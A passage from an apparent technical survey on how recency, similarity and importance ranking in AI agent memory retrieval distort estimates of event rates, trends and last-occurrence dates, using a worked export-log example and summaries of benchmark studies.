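Some designers try to limit the influence of recency by using it as a tie-breaker. *AgentIR* (2026) adds a recency bonus that is much smaller than the highest possible relevance score. In calibration on LongMemEval, adding the bonus proved more robust than multiplying by it. The bonus changes little when a few records clearly match the question better than the rest. But if the hundreds of nearly identical entries in an export log are tied on relevance, even a tiny bonus will select the newest.

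### When old records mislead

Favouring recent records is often right, as in Sheverev and colleagues' example of a user who has moved from Berlin to Lisbon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends fast decay in customer service, where preferences change quickly, and slow decay for legal and medical facts, which last longer. But decay does not lower the rank of every outdated fact. Mem0, a software company, gives an example in *Memory decay for long running agents*, a page about its own ranking feature. A memory of the user's employer stays highly relevant until the user changes jobs, and then the agent confidently names the wrong employer.

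Changing facts and changing rates need different treatment. When the user moves to Lisbon, "lives in Berlin" stops being true. But an export failure on day 97 doesn't change the fact that the export on day 12 succeeded. That success still belongs in the historical count, although it is now a worse guide to whether tomorrow's export will succeed.

Choosing how far back to look involves a trade-off between bias and variance. Older records can bring in an outdated rate, which is bias. Using fewer records leaves the estimate more exposed to chance, which is variance. The usual measure of that exposure is the standard error. For n independent jobs that each fail with probability p, it is

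standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the true rate is 20%, the standard error is about 9 points with 20 records and 4 points with 100.

The table below shows how well different selections estimate the current rate of 20%. The last column combines bias and standard error as √(bias² + standard error²).

| Records used | Expected estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Combined error (points) |
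|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest 8 | 20% | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Newest 20 | 20% | 0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Newest 100 | 20% | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Newest 200 | 11% | −9.0 | 2.1 | 9.2 |
| All 1,000, equally weighted | 3.8% | −16.2 | 0.6 | 16.2 |
| All 1,000, weighted by 0.995 per hour | 14.6% | −5.4 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

The newest 100 records do best because the rate changed exactly 100 jobs ago, which the agent can't know in advance. At the end of day 92, two days after the change, the newest 100 would still include 80 jobs from before the change and give an expected rate of only 5.6%, while the newest 20 would give 20%.

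The weighted average of all 1,000 records comes second, and you can calculate it without knowing when the change happened. But a program has to go through every record. If a model instead read 20 records drawn with the same weights, its estimate would have the same bias and a standard error of about eight points.

If the rate had never changed, using only recent records would have no benefit. At a steady 2%, the newest 20 records would contain no failures about two times in three, and an agent that treated their failure rate as the true rate would conclude that the export never fails. An estimate from the full log would usually be within about half a percentage point of 2%.

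It is also unclear how much the full three-part score improves on keeping only the newest records. *Measure Before You Manage* compared the two on eight coding tasks, with one run of each. Agents repeated an earlier tool call 0.75 times per task on average with the three-part score and 1.13 times with newest-first selection, a difference that chance could easily explain. The three-part score also needed 285 extra model calls to rate importance. The comparison did not test the agents' beliefs about how often things happened.

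### Exponential and power-law decay

In Generative Agents, a memory's recency score decays exponentially. Other designs borrow power-law decay from ACT-R, a computer model of the mind. Ding and colleagues trace the idea of decaying activation in agent memory to ACT-R.

*Memory for cognitive agents* (Sievers, 2026) connects a language model directly to ACT-R's memory. The model generates a phrase to remember and keywords for finding it, and ACT-R stores them together. The system also saves each memory's base-level activation, a score that combines how often and how recently the agent has used that memory, so the score survives a restart.

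Danig (2026), in *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems*, proposes a simpler formula:

B = log(n + 1) − d × log(t + 1) + β × κ

Here n is the number of times a record has proved useful, t is the time since such a use, and d is the decay rate. The middle term is the logarithm of (t + 1)^−d, so the decay follows a power law. The last term adds a bonus for salience (κ), weighted by β.

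However, the formula uses a single elapsed time, t, while ACT-R includes the age of each use. If t is measured from the latest use, a record that was useful 37 times last year and once today gets the same score as one that was useful 38 times today. ACT-R would score the second much higher. Danig calls the formula an engineering approximation and reports no measurements.

Danig's complete score adds B to relevance and several other terms, so it falls with the logarithm of age and the penalty keeps growing. In Generative Agents, with a weight of 1, age can lower a record's score by at most one point, and nearly all of that drop happens in the first month. If d is 0.5 and t is in days, a 60-day-old record scores 0.34 points less than a 30-day-old one under Danig's formula, compared with less than 0.03 in Generative Agents.

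The two kinds of decay also produce different samples when a program uses them to weight a random draw. The power law in the table is age^−0.5, with ages in whole days from 1 to 100.

| How the program chooses records | Expected share from the last ten days | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 10% | 3.8% |
| Power law, age^−0.5 | 27% | 6.9% |
| Exponential, 0.995 per hour | 70% | 14.6% |
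| Newest 20 only | 100% | 20% |

Power-law decay isn't always less biased than exponential decay, because the result depends on the decay rate. An exponential with a half-life of 50 days would give 5.1%, closer to the historical rate than the power law's 6.9%.

The more lasting difference is how often they select very old records. With these settings, a power-law sample of 20 records would include about six from the first half of the log, while only about 5% of exponential samples that size would include any. An agent that must notice slow changes, or compare this month with three months ago, needs some of those records.

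### Fading and deleting

Down-weighting old records keeps them in the store, so if a user asks for the historical rate, the program can drop the recency term and use all 1,000 records. It could not do this if the old records had been deleted.

Several memory systems do delete. An early one, MemoryBank, based its forgetting on Ebbinghaus's curve. *CAMeR* (2026) lists others, including Oblivion, which uses a plain exponential, and Expire-Span, which learns how long to keep each memory. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, give each record a strength that falls with its age t in days:

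strength = initial strength × exp(−λ × t^β)

FadeMem has a long-term layer for important records, with β = 0.8, and a short-term layer for the rest, with β = 1.2. Importance combines relevance to the recent context, frequency of use and recency. The decay rate λ is 0.1 for a record of zero importance and lower for more important ones. At λ = 0.1, a record's strength halves in 11.25 days in the long-term layer and 5.02 days in the short-term layer. Using a record strengthens it. FadeMem deletes a record when its strength falls below a threshold or when it has gone unused for too long.

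Suppose failures enter the long-term layer, routine successes enter the short-term layer, and the program deletes records that fall below 5% of their initial strength (a threshold invented for this example). At λ = 0.1 and without any reuse, failures last 70 days and successes last 17. By day 100, the store would contain about 32 failures and 149 successes, so failures would make up 17.7% of its records.

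That figure is not the failure rate for any period. The rate was 12.6% over the last 17 days, 4.6% over the last 70 and 3.8% overall. Nobody could work out the true rate from what remains unless the program kept a count of what it deleted.

Wei and colleagues tested how well FadeMem preserves facts. After 30 simulated days, it retained 82.1% of critical facts, such as a user's preferences, using 55% of the storage, while Mem0 retained 78.4% using 100%. Mem0 had deleted nothing, so the measure probably reflects what each system could find, which removing clutter can improve. But estimating how often something happens requires the uneventful records that look like clutter, because they supply the denominator.

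A size limit also deletes old records. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a library for simulations with LLM agents, ranks records by recency and importance in the style of Generative Agents. By default it keeps only the latest 200 records. For the export log, these would cover the last 20 days of jobs, and the store rate would be about 11% before any retrieval.

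A program can save space in the prompt without losing the record. In *Measure Before You Manage*, the software can replace an item in the agent's working memory with a pointer, a short reference that the agent can use to recall the full text.

### Language models that prefer newer dates

Recency can also affect retrieval when designers didn't intend it to. Many search systems include a reranker, which reorders the results of a faster first search, and some use a language model as the reranker. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether such models prefer passages that merely look new.

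The researchers used 129 queries from two standard collections for testing search engines. For each query, a language model ranked 100 passages by relevance. They then gave each passage an invented publication date, one year apart, from 1 January 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last. The model then ranked the dated passages again.

All seven models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5-7B and 72B) moved newer-looking passages into the top ten. The average date in the top ten shifted by between 0.8 years (Qwen2.5-72B, on one collection) and 4.8 years (Llama 3 8B, on the other). GPT-4o's shifts on the two collections were 1.3 and 1.4 years. The largest move by a single passage was 95 places.

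Dates differed by one year per place in the original ranking, so a shift of 4.8 years means that the new top ten had ranked, on average, 4.8 places lower than the old top ten. If the dates had completely overruled relevance, the shift would have been 90 years.

The design also makes it hard to separate a preference for new dates from general instability in the ranking. The original top ten had the oldest dates, so any reshuffling that brought in other passages would have made the top ten newer. A control run with the same date on every passage would have shown how much the ranking changes when dates don't differ.

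A second experiment had a similar weakness. Four of the models chose between pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the passage each model had preferred 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. On average, the models switched their choice in between 8.9% (Qwen2.5-72B) and 25.2% (Llama 3 8B) of cases. No condition gave the preferred passage the newer date, so some of these switches could have happened with any change to the prompt.

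Even so, the results are a reason to test rerankers in agent memory, where records usually carry dates. If a reranker favours newer dates, the retrieved set will lean towards recent jobs even when the recency weight is zero. The size of the effect in a current agent is unknown, since the tested models are from 2023 and 2024 and the passages were not memory records. A developer could measure it by reranking the same records with real dates, shuffled dates and no dates.

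## Ranking by similarity and importance: when the question selects its own evidence

Ranking by similarity, unlike ranking by recency, returns different records depending on what the user asks. This skews the evidence when the question is about frequency. For example, "How often does the export fail?" resembles the records of failed exports more than those of successful ones, so the search returns mostly failures even when failures are rare.

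### What a search for failures returns

The export agent's memory store holds records of all 1,000 jobs, including 38 failures. Suppose a typical failure record reads "Export failed: connection timed out" and a typical success record reads "Export completed: 12,400 rows written".

All the records are about exports, so they are all fairly similar to the question, but the failures score higher because they also match the word "fail". Suppose the failures score between 0.70 and 0.80 and the successes between 0.50 and 0.60 (invented figures). The 38 failures then rank above all 962 successes, so the top 20 records, which the system keeps, are all failures.

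The store rate equals the event rate, 3.8%, so there is no storage gap. The retrieved rate is 100%, so the retrieval gap is +96.2 points. But the 20 retrieved records understate the number of failures, which was 38.

Real rankings don't separate failures from successes perfectly. "Export finished without failures" describes a success but would probably score well. Even so, a partial preference for failures is enough to distort the failure rate. If the top 20 contained ten failures and ten successes, the retrieved rate would be 50%, because the search would have returned 26% of all failures but only 1% of all successes.

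Four effects are at work, and they don't all push in the same direction:

| Effect | Estimated failure rate | Estimated number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The results leave out successes | Up | None |
| The search returns at most k records | Down, if the agent knows the total number of jobs | Down |
| The query's wording favours some records | Up if it mentions failures, down if it mentions successes | Down if it misses some failures |
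| Near-duplicates take up places | Either way | Up if the agent counts copies as separate failures, down if copies displace other failures |

### The missing denominator and the cap on counts

A cautious model might decline to give a rate because it has no successes to compare with. Telling it the total number of jobs would correct the denominator, but the limit on k would still exclude 18 failures. The model would divide 20 failures by 1,000 jobs and get 2%, about half the true rate.

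Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) state this limit in general form in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*. If a system reads only the k best-matching pieces of text and the true count is much larger than k, most of the relevant items never reach the model, so it systematically undercounts. When each record describes one event, the count cannot exceed k. A record that summarises a bad week may describe several failures, which raises the cap but doesn't remove it.

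The cap also hides change. When k = 20, a search returns 20 failures whether the store holds 20 or 500. An agent that searches its memory every month to check whether the export is failing more often would see 20 failures each time, even if the total had doubled.

### How the wording changes the evidence

If the user asks "How often does the export succeed?", the same store returns 20 successes. The agent could then report a 100% success rate a minute after reporting a 100% failure rate, even though the two rates should add up to 100%.

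In Bordalo and colleagues' model, people also search their memories for the alternative. A developer could copy this by having the agent run one search for failures and one for successes, with ten results each. But top-k retrieval fills all ten places in both searches. Because the developer made the searches the same size, about half the combined results would be failures whether the true failure rate was 2% or 90%.

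Many agents write their own search queries, so the agent's wording matters as well as the user's. An agent asked whether the export is reliable might search for "export errors" or for "successful exports", and that choice could determine the answer before the model reads any records.

Wording can also make a search miss relevant events. A record that reads "connection reset by peer" describes a failure without using the word, so a search for failures may rank it below some successes. Zhu and colleagues traced a similar case with the question "How many papers apply to the legal domain?" An ordinary similarity search missed one of the relevant passages because its wording differed too much from the question's. Their system filtered the text for words such as "legal" and "law", loosened or tightened the filter as needed, and found all the evidence.

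This kind of miss lowers the count, and its effect on the rate depends on which record is retrieved instead. If that record is another failure, the retrieved rate stays at 100%.

### Near-duplicates

An agent may record one failure several times, with separate records for the error message, each retry and its apology to the user. If every failure leaves four records, the top 20 records may cover only five failures. The agent will count 20 failures if it treats each record as a separate failure, or five if it recognises the duplicates, and both are well below the true count of 38.

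Records can also look alike because similar things really happened many times. Suppose 30 of the 38 failures were timeouts and eight were permission errors, and the timeout records match the query slightly better. The top 20 will all be timeouts. Timeouts were 79% of the failures, but the agent may conclude that the export fails only by timing out and never suggest checking the permissions.

Agent memories are especially prone to this. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* that an agent's history is one continuous stream that repeats events and wording far more than a typical document collection does.

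*MemCoRe* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured repetition in A-MEM, a system that turns each conversational turn into a note. They built 5,882 notes from the conversations in LoCoMo, a benchmark for long-term memory, and retrieved the 20 most similar notes for each of 1,986 questions. On average, 28.2% of the note pairs in a result set were near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. That is about 54 of the 190 possible pairs, roughly what 11 almost identical notes would produce. The results missed nearly half of the notes needed to answer the questions.

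The researchers say redundant notes crowded out the missing evidence. That is plausible, but these two measurements don't show how much of the loss the duplicates caused. Notes could also be missing because their wording differed from the question's.

### When importance scores favour dramatic events

Some retrieval rules, including those in Generative Agents and *AgentIR*, also use an importance score. A language model asked to rate the importance of each export record from 1 to 10 might give every failure an 8 and every success a 2.

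With this kind of score, even a neutral question can return only failures. Suppose the user asks "What has the export been doing?", and every record matches the question equally well. Under the equal weights of Generative Agents, rescaling gives failures an importance score of 1 and successes a score of 0. Every failure therefore gets one point from importance and usually a little more from recency. A success gets at most one point, from recency, and only if it is the newest record in the store. No success can outrank a failure, however old the failure is, so the top 20 are again all failures.

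Ranking by importance also makes the failures look worse than they are. Suppose two of the 38 failures lost customer data, and the model rated both 10 for importance. If importance alone determined the ranking, both would be in the top 20, so data loss would appear in 10% of the retrieved failures, compared with 5.3% of all failures.

Dramatic events still belong in the prompt because, as Lieder and colleagues point out, small samples often miss them. In the experiment reported in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who learned the odds from experience chose as though rare outcomes happened less often than they did. The effect was weaker when the rare outcome was also extreme. People may underweight rare outcomes because they rely on small samples. An agent that reads a few randomly chosen records has the same problem, and an importance score helps correct it.

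But seeking out rare events distorts averages. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, people chose which parts of a set of numbers to sample. When the numbers were skewed, they sampled the rare values too often, so the average of what they saw was wrong. Their errors were smaller when they could draw 20 samples instead of 10.

Whether over-representing failures does any harm depends on the decision. If a precaution costs c and prevents a failure that would cost L, it is worth taking when the failure probability p satisfies

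p > c / L

Suppose a failed export costs €500 and a check that would prevent it costs €10. The check is worthwhile if the failure rate is above 2%. At the true rate of 3.8%, it avoids an expected loss of €19. An agent that saw 10 random records and no failures might skip the check, while one that saw 20 failures would make the right choice despite greatly overestimating the rate.

If the check cost €100, it would be worthwhile only at a failure rate above 20%. The agent that saw 20 failures would still run it, spending €100 each time to avoid an expected loss of €19. So it makes sense to use importance scores to ensure that the agent considers failures and knows their cost (L in the formula), but the agent needs a different source for the failure rate, p.

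### Evidence from questions about whole collections

No benchmark covered here measures how accurately an agent estimates an event rate under different retrieval rules. The closest evidence comes from questions that require counting, sorting or adding up items across a collection.

*Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* introduces GlobalQA, a set of over 13,000 questions about more than 2,000 résumés. The questions involve counting the people who meet a condition, finding the highest or lowest value, sorting people, and listing the top few. To get reliable answers, the researchers first had an agent carry out a series of search and calculation steps, then turned those steps into a question.

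Each question requires between two and 50 résumés, and 42.6% of the questions require more than 20. The systems retrieved 20 at a time, so a single search could not supply all the résumés for those questions. The table shows the results with the language model Qwen2.5-14B. The F1 score measures how well the words of an answer match the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

| Method | How it finds evidence | Counting | Average over all tasks |
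|---|---|---|---|
| StandardRAG | One similarity search | 0.93 | 1.51 |
| FLARE | Searches again when the model is unsure | 2.33 | 0.55 |
| IRCoT | Searches after each step of reasoning | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| HyperGraphRAG | Follows links in a graph built from the text | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| GlobalRAG | Retrieves whole résumés, filters them and uses calculation tools | 0.01 | 6.63 |

These methods can work on other kinds of questions. With a smaller model, IRCoT scored 41.1 on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on a few linked documents, but 1.02 on GlobalQA.

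GlobalRAG, the researchers' own system, did better than the other methods on every task except counting. It scored 14.65 on sorting, 7.92 on listing the top few and 4.80 on finding the highest or lowest value, while no other method reached 2 on any of the three. It scored close to zero on counting, even though it has a counting tool. FLARE had the best counting score but retrieved almost none of the right résumés, which suggests that its few correct answers were guesses.

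The scores can't show whether the systems counted too high or too low. If the correct count is 38, an answer of 37 gets no more credit than an answer of 3. The language models are also small and date from 2024, so a current model would probably make better use of the same résumés.

However, even a better model could not read résumés that the search failed to return, and GlobalQA measures retrieval separately. StandardRAG scored 8.09 out of 100 for finding the right documents, a score that combines the share of retrieved résumés that were needed with the share of needed résumés that were retrieved. A search that ranked every needed résumé first would score at least 18 on any question in the benchmark, and 57 on a question that needed 50 résumés. So the limit of 20 résumés is only part of the problem, because most of the 20 retrieved were the wrong ones.

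*AgentIR* shows how one missing record changes a total. One question in LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term chat memory, is how many days the user spent camping. A lexical search, which matches words and gives rare ones more weight, found only a three-day trip to Big Sur, and the answer was 3. A search that combined word matching, embeddings and a small bonus for recency also found a session about another trip, and the answer was 8.

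The lexical search missed the other trip because it ranked it too low. The cap did not cause the error, since both methods passed five sessions to the model and the answer needed only two. Nothing in the record of the Big Sur trip indicates that another trip is missing, so 3 looks like a complete answer.

The combined search helps less overall than in this example. Over all 500 questions, it led to correct answers 25.4% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the lexical search, a difference of four questions.

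### Retrieving more records

If 20 records are too few, the obvious remedy is to retrieve more. For the export log, with all the failures ranked first, a larger k has these effects:

| k | Failures retrieved | Retrieved rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 38 | 38 | 100% |
| 100 | 38 | 38% |
| 500 | 38 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

The count is right once k reaches 38, but the retrieved rate is right only when the agent retrieves the whole store. An agent that knows the total number of jobs could stop at k = 100 and divide 38 by 1,000. It can't know in advance that there are 38 failures, but a long run of successes at the end of the list would suggest that it had found most of them.

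In practice, many relevant records rank far down the list. *QO-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested searches over 22,984 news articles about company events such as mergers and changes of chief executive. For questions that required counting or grouping events, the top ten results contained 11.4% of the articles that supported the answer, and the top 200 contained 45.4%. Retrieving more results was less useful because the search kept returning near-duplicate articles about events it had already found.

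Smaller collections show the same pattern. *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026) tested retrieval from personal chat history in a messaging app. Of 17 questions that combined information from several places, nine failed when the system retrieved the top five results. Retrieving ten fixed two of them, and retrieving 20 fixed four in total. These questions needed 2.35 chunks of text on average, so five results should usually have been enough.

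Some memories rank so low that no reasonable k would include them. When the memory system Mem0 receives new information, it looks up existing memories that may need updating. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) found 18 memories that Mem0 needed but never retrieved. Their median rank was 139 out of 291. Replacing k with a minimum similarity score would not reliably find them either, because their scores of about 0.45 to 0.60 did not separate them from the rest.

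Retrieving more records can also make the final count worse. Zhu and colleagues measured the error in a count as a share of the true count:

error = |estimated count − true count| / true count

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, counted items in a collection of 45 research papers. With ordinary similarity search, its mean error rose from 0.46 at k = 5 to 1.86 at k = 50, while the median error stayed between 0.43 and 0.50.

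An undercount can't produce an error above 1, because the lowest possible count is zero. A mean error of 1.86 therefore shows that some counts were more than double the truth. The search at k = 50 still found only 7.2% of the relevant passages, so the model was probably counting items in irrelevant passages. The larger k removed the cap but replaced some undercounts with large overcounts.

GlobalQA reports a similar problem. IRCoT did best with ten retrieved résumés and was worse with 30 than with five. GlobalRAG, which uses a language model to filter out irrelevant résumés, kept improving up to 30, the largest number tested.

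Models also have more trouble using longer prompts. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy on questions that require combining several documents falls steeply as the prompt grows. In *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), 34 of 127 failures occurred even though the search had returned the right evidence, because similar but irrelevant text crowded it out.

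### Retrieving more varied records

Another remedy is to avoid retrieving records that resemble those already chosen. Hu and colleagues' system, xMemory, breaks an agent's history into separate facts and organises them into groups. It then selects groups and facts one at a time, each time taking the candidate with the highest value of

new coverage + similarity to the query

A candidate covers itself and its closest neighbours in memory. Neighbours that an earlier choice has covered add nothing, so a near-copy of a chosen fact can be selected only if it matches the query very closely.

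On LoCoMo, with GPT-5 nano as the reader, xMemory scored 50.0, compared with 38.9 for an ordinary top-20 similarity search, and used fewer tokens. xMemory differs from ordinary search in several other ways, so the selection rule may account for only part of the improvement. The questions also tested facts and the connections between them, not rates.

A diversity rule should help with some of the problems in the export log. If one failure left four records, the rule would tend to choose one of them and leave room for other failures. It would also be more likely to return a permission error alongside the timeouts, and perhaps a success.

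But a varied set of records is not necessarily representative. Suppose the log falls into three groups of similar records, with 962 successes, 30 timeouts and eight permission errors. A rule that takes one record from each group returns two failures and one success, a retrieved failure rate of 67%. It also makes permission errors look as common as timeouts. If the successes in the same log happened to form seven groups, perhaps because the agent exports seven kinds of file, the rule would return two failures and seven successes, or 22%, even though the log's actual failure rate would be unchanged.

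The rule treats the 962 successes as redundant because they all look alike. They are redundant for learning what can happen when the export runs, but the failure rate has to include each one in its denominator because each was a separate job.

The failure rate in a random draw of 20 records would average 3.8% over many draws, but about 46% of those draws would contain no failures, so random sampling is a poor way to learn what failures look like. The varied set in this example always includes a timeout and a permission error, but its failure rate would be wrong no matter how many times the agent repeated the search.

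## Judging when something last happened

The export's failure rate depends on all 1,000 records, but the date of its last failure depends on only one. If the prompt includes that record with the right date, the agent can answer correctly even if the other records are unrepresentative. If not, the agent can't tell from the prompt that a later failure is missing.

### Three dates for one event

A record can have an event time (when the event happened), a write time (when the system stored the record) and an access time (when a search last returned it). Suppose an export failed on day 60, an engineer first told the agent about it on day 95, the system stored the record that day, and a search returned it on day 99. On day 100, the failure is 40 days old, the record is five days old, and the last access was one day ago.

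Only the event time shows when the export failed. Write times are useful for other questions, such as "Did I know about the trip before I paid for it?", an example from *Time and Space* (2026). A system that stores a single timestamp has to use it for both kinds of question. *LEDGER* (2026) also distinguishes event time from write time, but its system assumes that they are the same. That is reasonable for a log that software writes as each job finishes, but not when a user mentions last month's problem today.

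Many retrieval rules, including the one in Generative Agents, score a record's recency by when it was last accessed. *Time-weighted integration*, a documentation page for the LangChain software library, describes a similar rule and notes that frequently accessed records stay "fresh". *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system that stores event times but still scores recency by last use, so that facts that remain useful aren't penalized for their age.

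This works well for a user's allergy, but it can rank an old event above a newer one. With the Generative Agents decay of 0.5% per hour, the failure from day 60 has a recency score of 0.89 on day 100, because a search returned it the day before. A failure logged on day 97 and not retrieved since scores only 0.70. If the agent assumes the top record is the newest, or if the record shows no event date, it will mistake the older failure for the latest one. Each time a search returns the older record, its recency score rises again.

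The time a record was written can also make an old event look recent. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, gives the example of "last Friday", which is ambiguous unless the system works out the date from the day of the conversation. Some designers warn the model about this in the prompt. One prompt, in *From Memory Hits to Answerable Evidence* (2026), tells the model not to treat a record's date by itself as the event's date. Another, in *Recall What Is Missing* (2026), explains that an event probably happened shortly before the date on which someone mentioned it. These warnings show that designers expect the mistake, but not how often models make it.

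Documents can also arrive out of order. In a test from *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026), a memory system receives a decision dated 10 March 2025, followed by an evaluation dated 20 January. A system that relied on write times would treat the evaluation as newer and might overwrite the decision.

A record's age can't show whether an event is still to come, either. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) proves this for any retrieval rule whose only information about time is the age of each record. If two memory stores differ only in that an appointment is a week away in one and was a week ago in the other, the rule ranks their records identically. It therefore can't rank the appointment high when it is upcoming and low when it has passed. If the two cases are equally likely, the rule is wrong half the time.

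### Knowing the date without using it

An agent with the right event date still has to compare it with today's date. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented Chinese conversations about appointments such as health checks and visa interviews. The user returned 30 or 120 days after the appointment and asked how to plan the evening. The stored notes still contained instructions for preparing for the appointment, and the model could use a clock tool.

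Even after checking the clock, models treated the past appointment as upcoming in 42 of 92 replies. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never made the mistake in 21 replies, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it in 20 of 24. The models usually detected that the date had passed. In 116 of the 346 replies with visible reasoning, across several versions of the test, the model wrote that the appointment was over and then told the user to prepare for it.

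Putting the current date in the prompt reduced the number of cases with the error from 71 to 28 out of 118 matched cases. When the software also did the comparison and told the model that the date had passed, the error disappeared. This suggests giving the export agent "failed three days ago" instead of two dates to subtract.

But the comparison doesn't show what happened at the appointment. When models had the comparison, 102 of 189 replies used wording associated with completion, although no record showed whether the user had attended. That count probably overstates the problem because it came from word matching and includes hedged statements.

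### Missing records push dates in one direction

Suppose every record has the correct event date and describes a real failure. The retrieved failures are then a subset of all the failures, so

latest retrieved date ≤ true latest date

earliest retrieved date ≥ true earliest date

Missing records can make the last failure seem longer ago than it was and the first failure seem more recent than it was, but never the reverse. The period between them can therefore look too short, but never too long.

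This holds for any retrieval rule, but the size of the error depends on the rule. Suppose all 38 failures match the question equally well and the search returns 20 of them without regard to date. The chance of missing the newest is 18/38, or about 47%, and the chance of missing the oldest is the same. If a search returns n of m failures in this way, the average number of failures later than the newest one retrieved is

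(m − n) / (n + 1)

Here that is 18/21, or about 0.86. The export has recently been failing twice a day, so the agent's answer for the last failure will be, on average, less than half a day too early. Failures used to happen about once every five days, so its answer for the first failure will be about four days too late. If the search returned only eight failures, the average error would grow to 1.7 days for the last failure and about 17 days for the first.

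The error can be much larger for rare events. Suppose two of the 38 failures lost customer data, on days 10 and 95, and the user asks on day 100 when the export last lost data. If the agent retrieves 20 failures at random, it has a 53% chance of retrieving the data loss from day 95. It has a 26% chance of retrieving the day 10 loss but not the day 95 one, in which case it answers "90 days ago" instead of "five days ago". It has a 22% chance of retrieving neither, and then it finds no data loss.

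*MemTrace* (2026), an analysis of errors in memory systems, describes a case in which a search returned an old record with a count of 27 bird species but missed a later one that updated the total to 32.

When an agent runs several searches to find when something last happened, it is better to take the latest date found than to average the dates. Their errors all make the date too early, so averaging doesn't remove them. If the records are accurate, another search can only bring the latest date closer to the truth or leave it unchanged. The searches need different wording, or they will return the same records. The agent can also say "the latest failure I found was on day 95", which remains true even if there was a later one.

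The direction of an error is also a clue to its cause. If an agent gives a date later than the true last failure, missing records can't be the reason. The agent may have used the time a record was written instead of the time the failure happened, or counted a success or a planned job as a failure.

### When a familiar problem looks new

When records are ranked by recency, the agent usually dates the last failure correctly but can be badly wrong about the first. Exports had failed occasionally since the first week, and the failure rate rose around day 90. The newest 20 export records cover only days 99 and 100, so the earliest failure among them probably happened on day 99, and the agent may conclude that the trouble has just started.

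Recency ranking can also hide a problem that has ended. Suppose the eight permission errors were the first eight failures, all in the first 40 days, and an engineer then fixed the cause. If another permission error appears on day 101, none of the newest 20 records will resemble it. The agent may say this has never happened before and investigate from scratch, although the old records could help it find the earlier fix.

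### Trends need two rates

To tell whether failures are becoming more common, you need the number of failures and the number of jobs in each of two periods. The dates of the first and last failures aren't enough. In the export, 18 of the 900 early jobs failed and 20 of the 100 recent ones did, so the failure rate rose from 2% to 20% even though the number of failures barely changed. If the company had run 1,000 jobs in the last ten days, the same 20 failures would have meant the rate was still 2%.

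An agent can sometimes identify a trend from an incomplete set of failures. If the search returns 20 of the 38 failures without regard to date, on average about 9.5 will come from the first period and 10.5 from the second. Dividing by the number of jobs in each period gives rates of about 1.1% and 10.5%. Both rates are too low by the same factor, so the tenfold increase between them is correct. Ranking by recency makes this comparison impossible because the newest 20 records include none from the first period.

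Memory systems struggle even with simpler questions about change. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 systems in *MemTrace*, a benchmark that shares its name with the error analysis. With the longest histories, the systems correctly answered 26% to 45% of questions about a fact's current state, 24% to 51% of those about an earlier state, and 5% to 20% of those about how the fact had changed.

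Long and colleagues report that when systems failed, the evidence was retrievable about ten times as often as it was missing. But they checked this with a separate search tool that only had to find the conversation containing the evidence, so the result doesn't show that the evidence was in the prompt when the model answered. The questions are also about facts such as a person's job, where a few records can describe the whole history, rather than rates that depend on hundreds of records.

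### What temporal benchmarks measure

Most of the evidence about dates in agent memory comes from two benchmarks. In LongMemEval-S, a version of LongMemEval, 133 of the 500 questions are temporal. In the part of LoCoMo that researchers usually test, 321 of the 1,540 are. According to *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026), LongMemEval's temporal questions involve ordering or relating dated events. Another 78 LongMemEval questions test updates, where one conversation states a fact and a later one changes it.

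Retrieval causes only some of the errors. *SAGE* (2026) examined 22 wrong answers to LongMemEval's temporal questions. Evidence was missing in 12 cases, the model miscalculated a length of time in seven, and it confused the order of events or another time condition in three. In one case, the model had records from 10 and 24 January in its prompt but calculated the gap as 25 days instead of 14.

The prompt also has to include the dates. *post-graph-rag* (2026) tested this by changing only whether the answering model received the dates between which each fact was valid, keeping the memory, questions and judges the same. Including the dates raised accuracy by 38.4 percentage points on temporal questions and 16.3 points on updates.

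### Searching by time

Similarity search has particular trouble with recurring events. A phrase like "had dinner with family" may describe hundreds of records in one year, and often only the date distinguishes them. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory*, trained a small language model to predict which dates a question is about. Records from those dates get a bonus. Other records keep their full similarity score for up to 14 days outside the predicted period, then lose five percentage points per day until only 30% remains. A dinner 24 days outside the period keeps half its score. This penalty depends on the distance from the predicted period, whereas an ordinary recency weight depends on the distance from today.

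The system correctly answered 61.5% of 408 questions about two invented people, each with about 13,000 entries covering a year. Similarity search alone answered 51.5% correctly. The method depends on predicting the right dates. On LoCoMo, the predicted periods covered only 76% of the dates needed, and the system scored 71.7% on temporal questions. It scored 79.1% when given the correct periods.

Users can also get dates wrong. *SodaMem* (2026) gives the example of someone who says "two months ago" about something that happened three months ago. A strict date filter would exclude the right record, so SodaMem gives records with matching dates a bonus instead.

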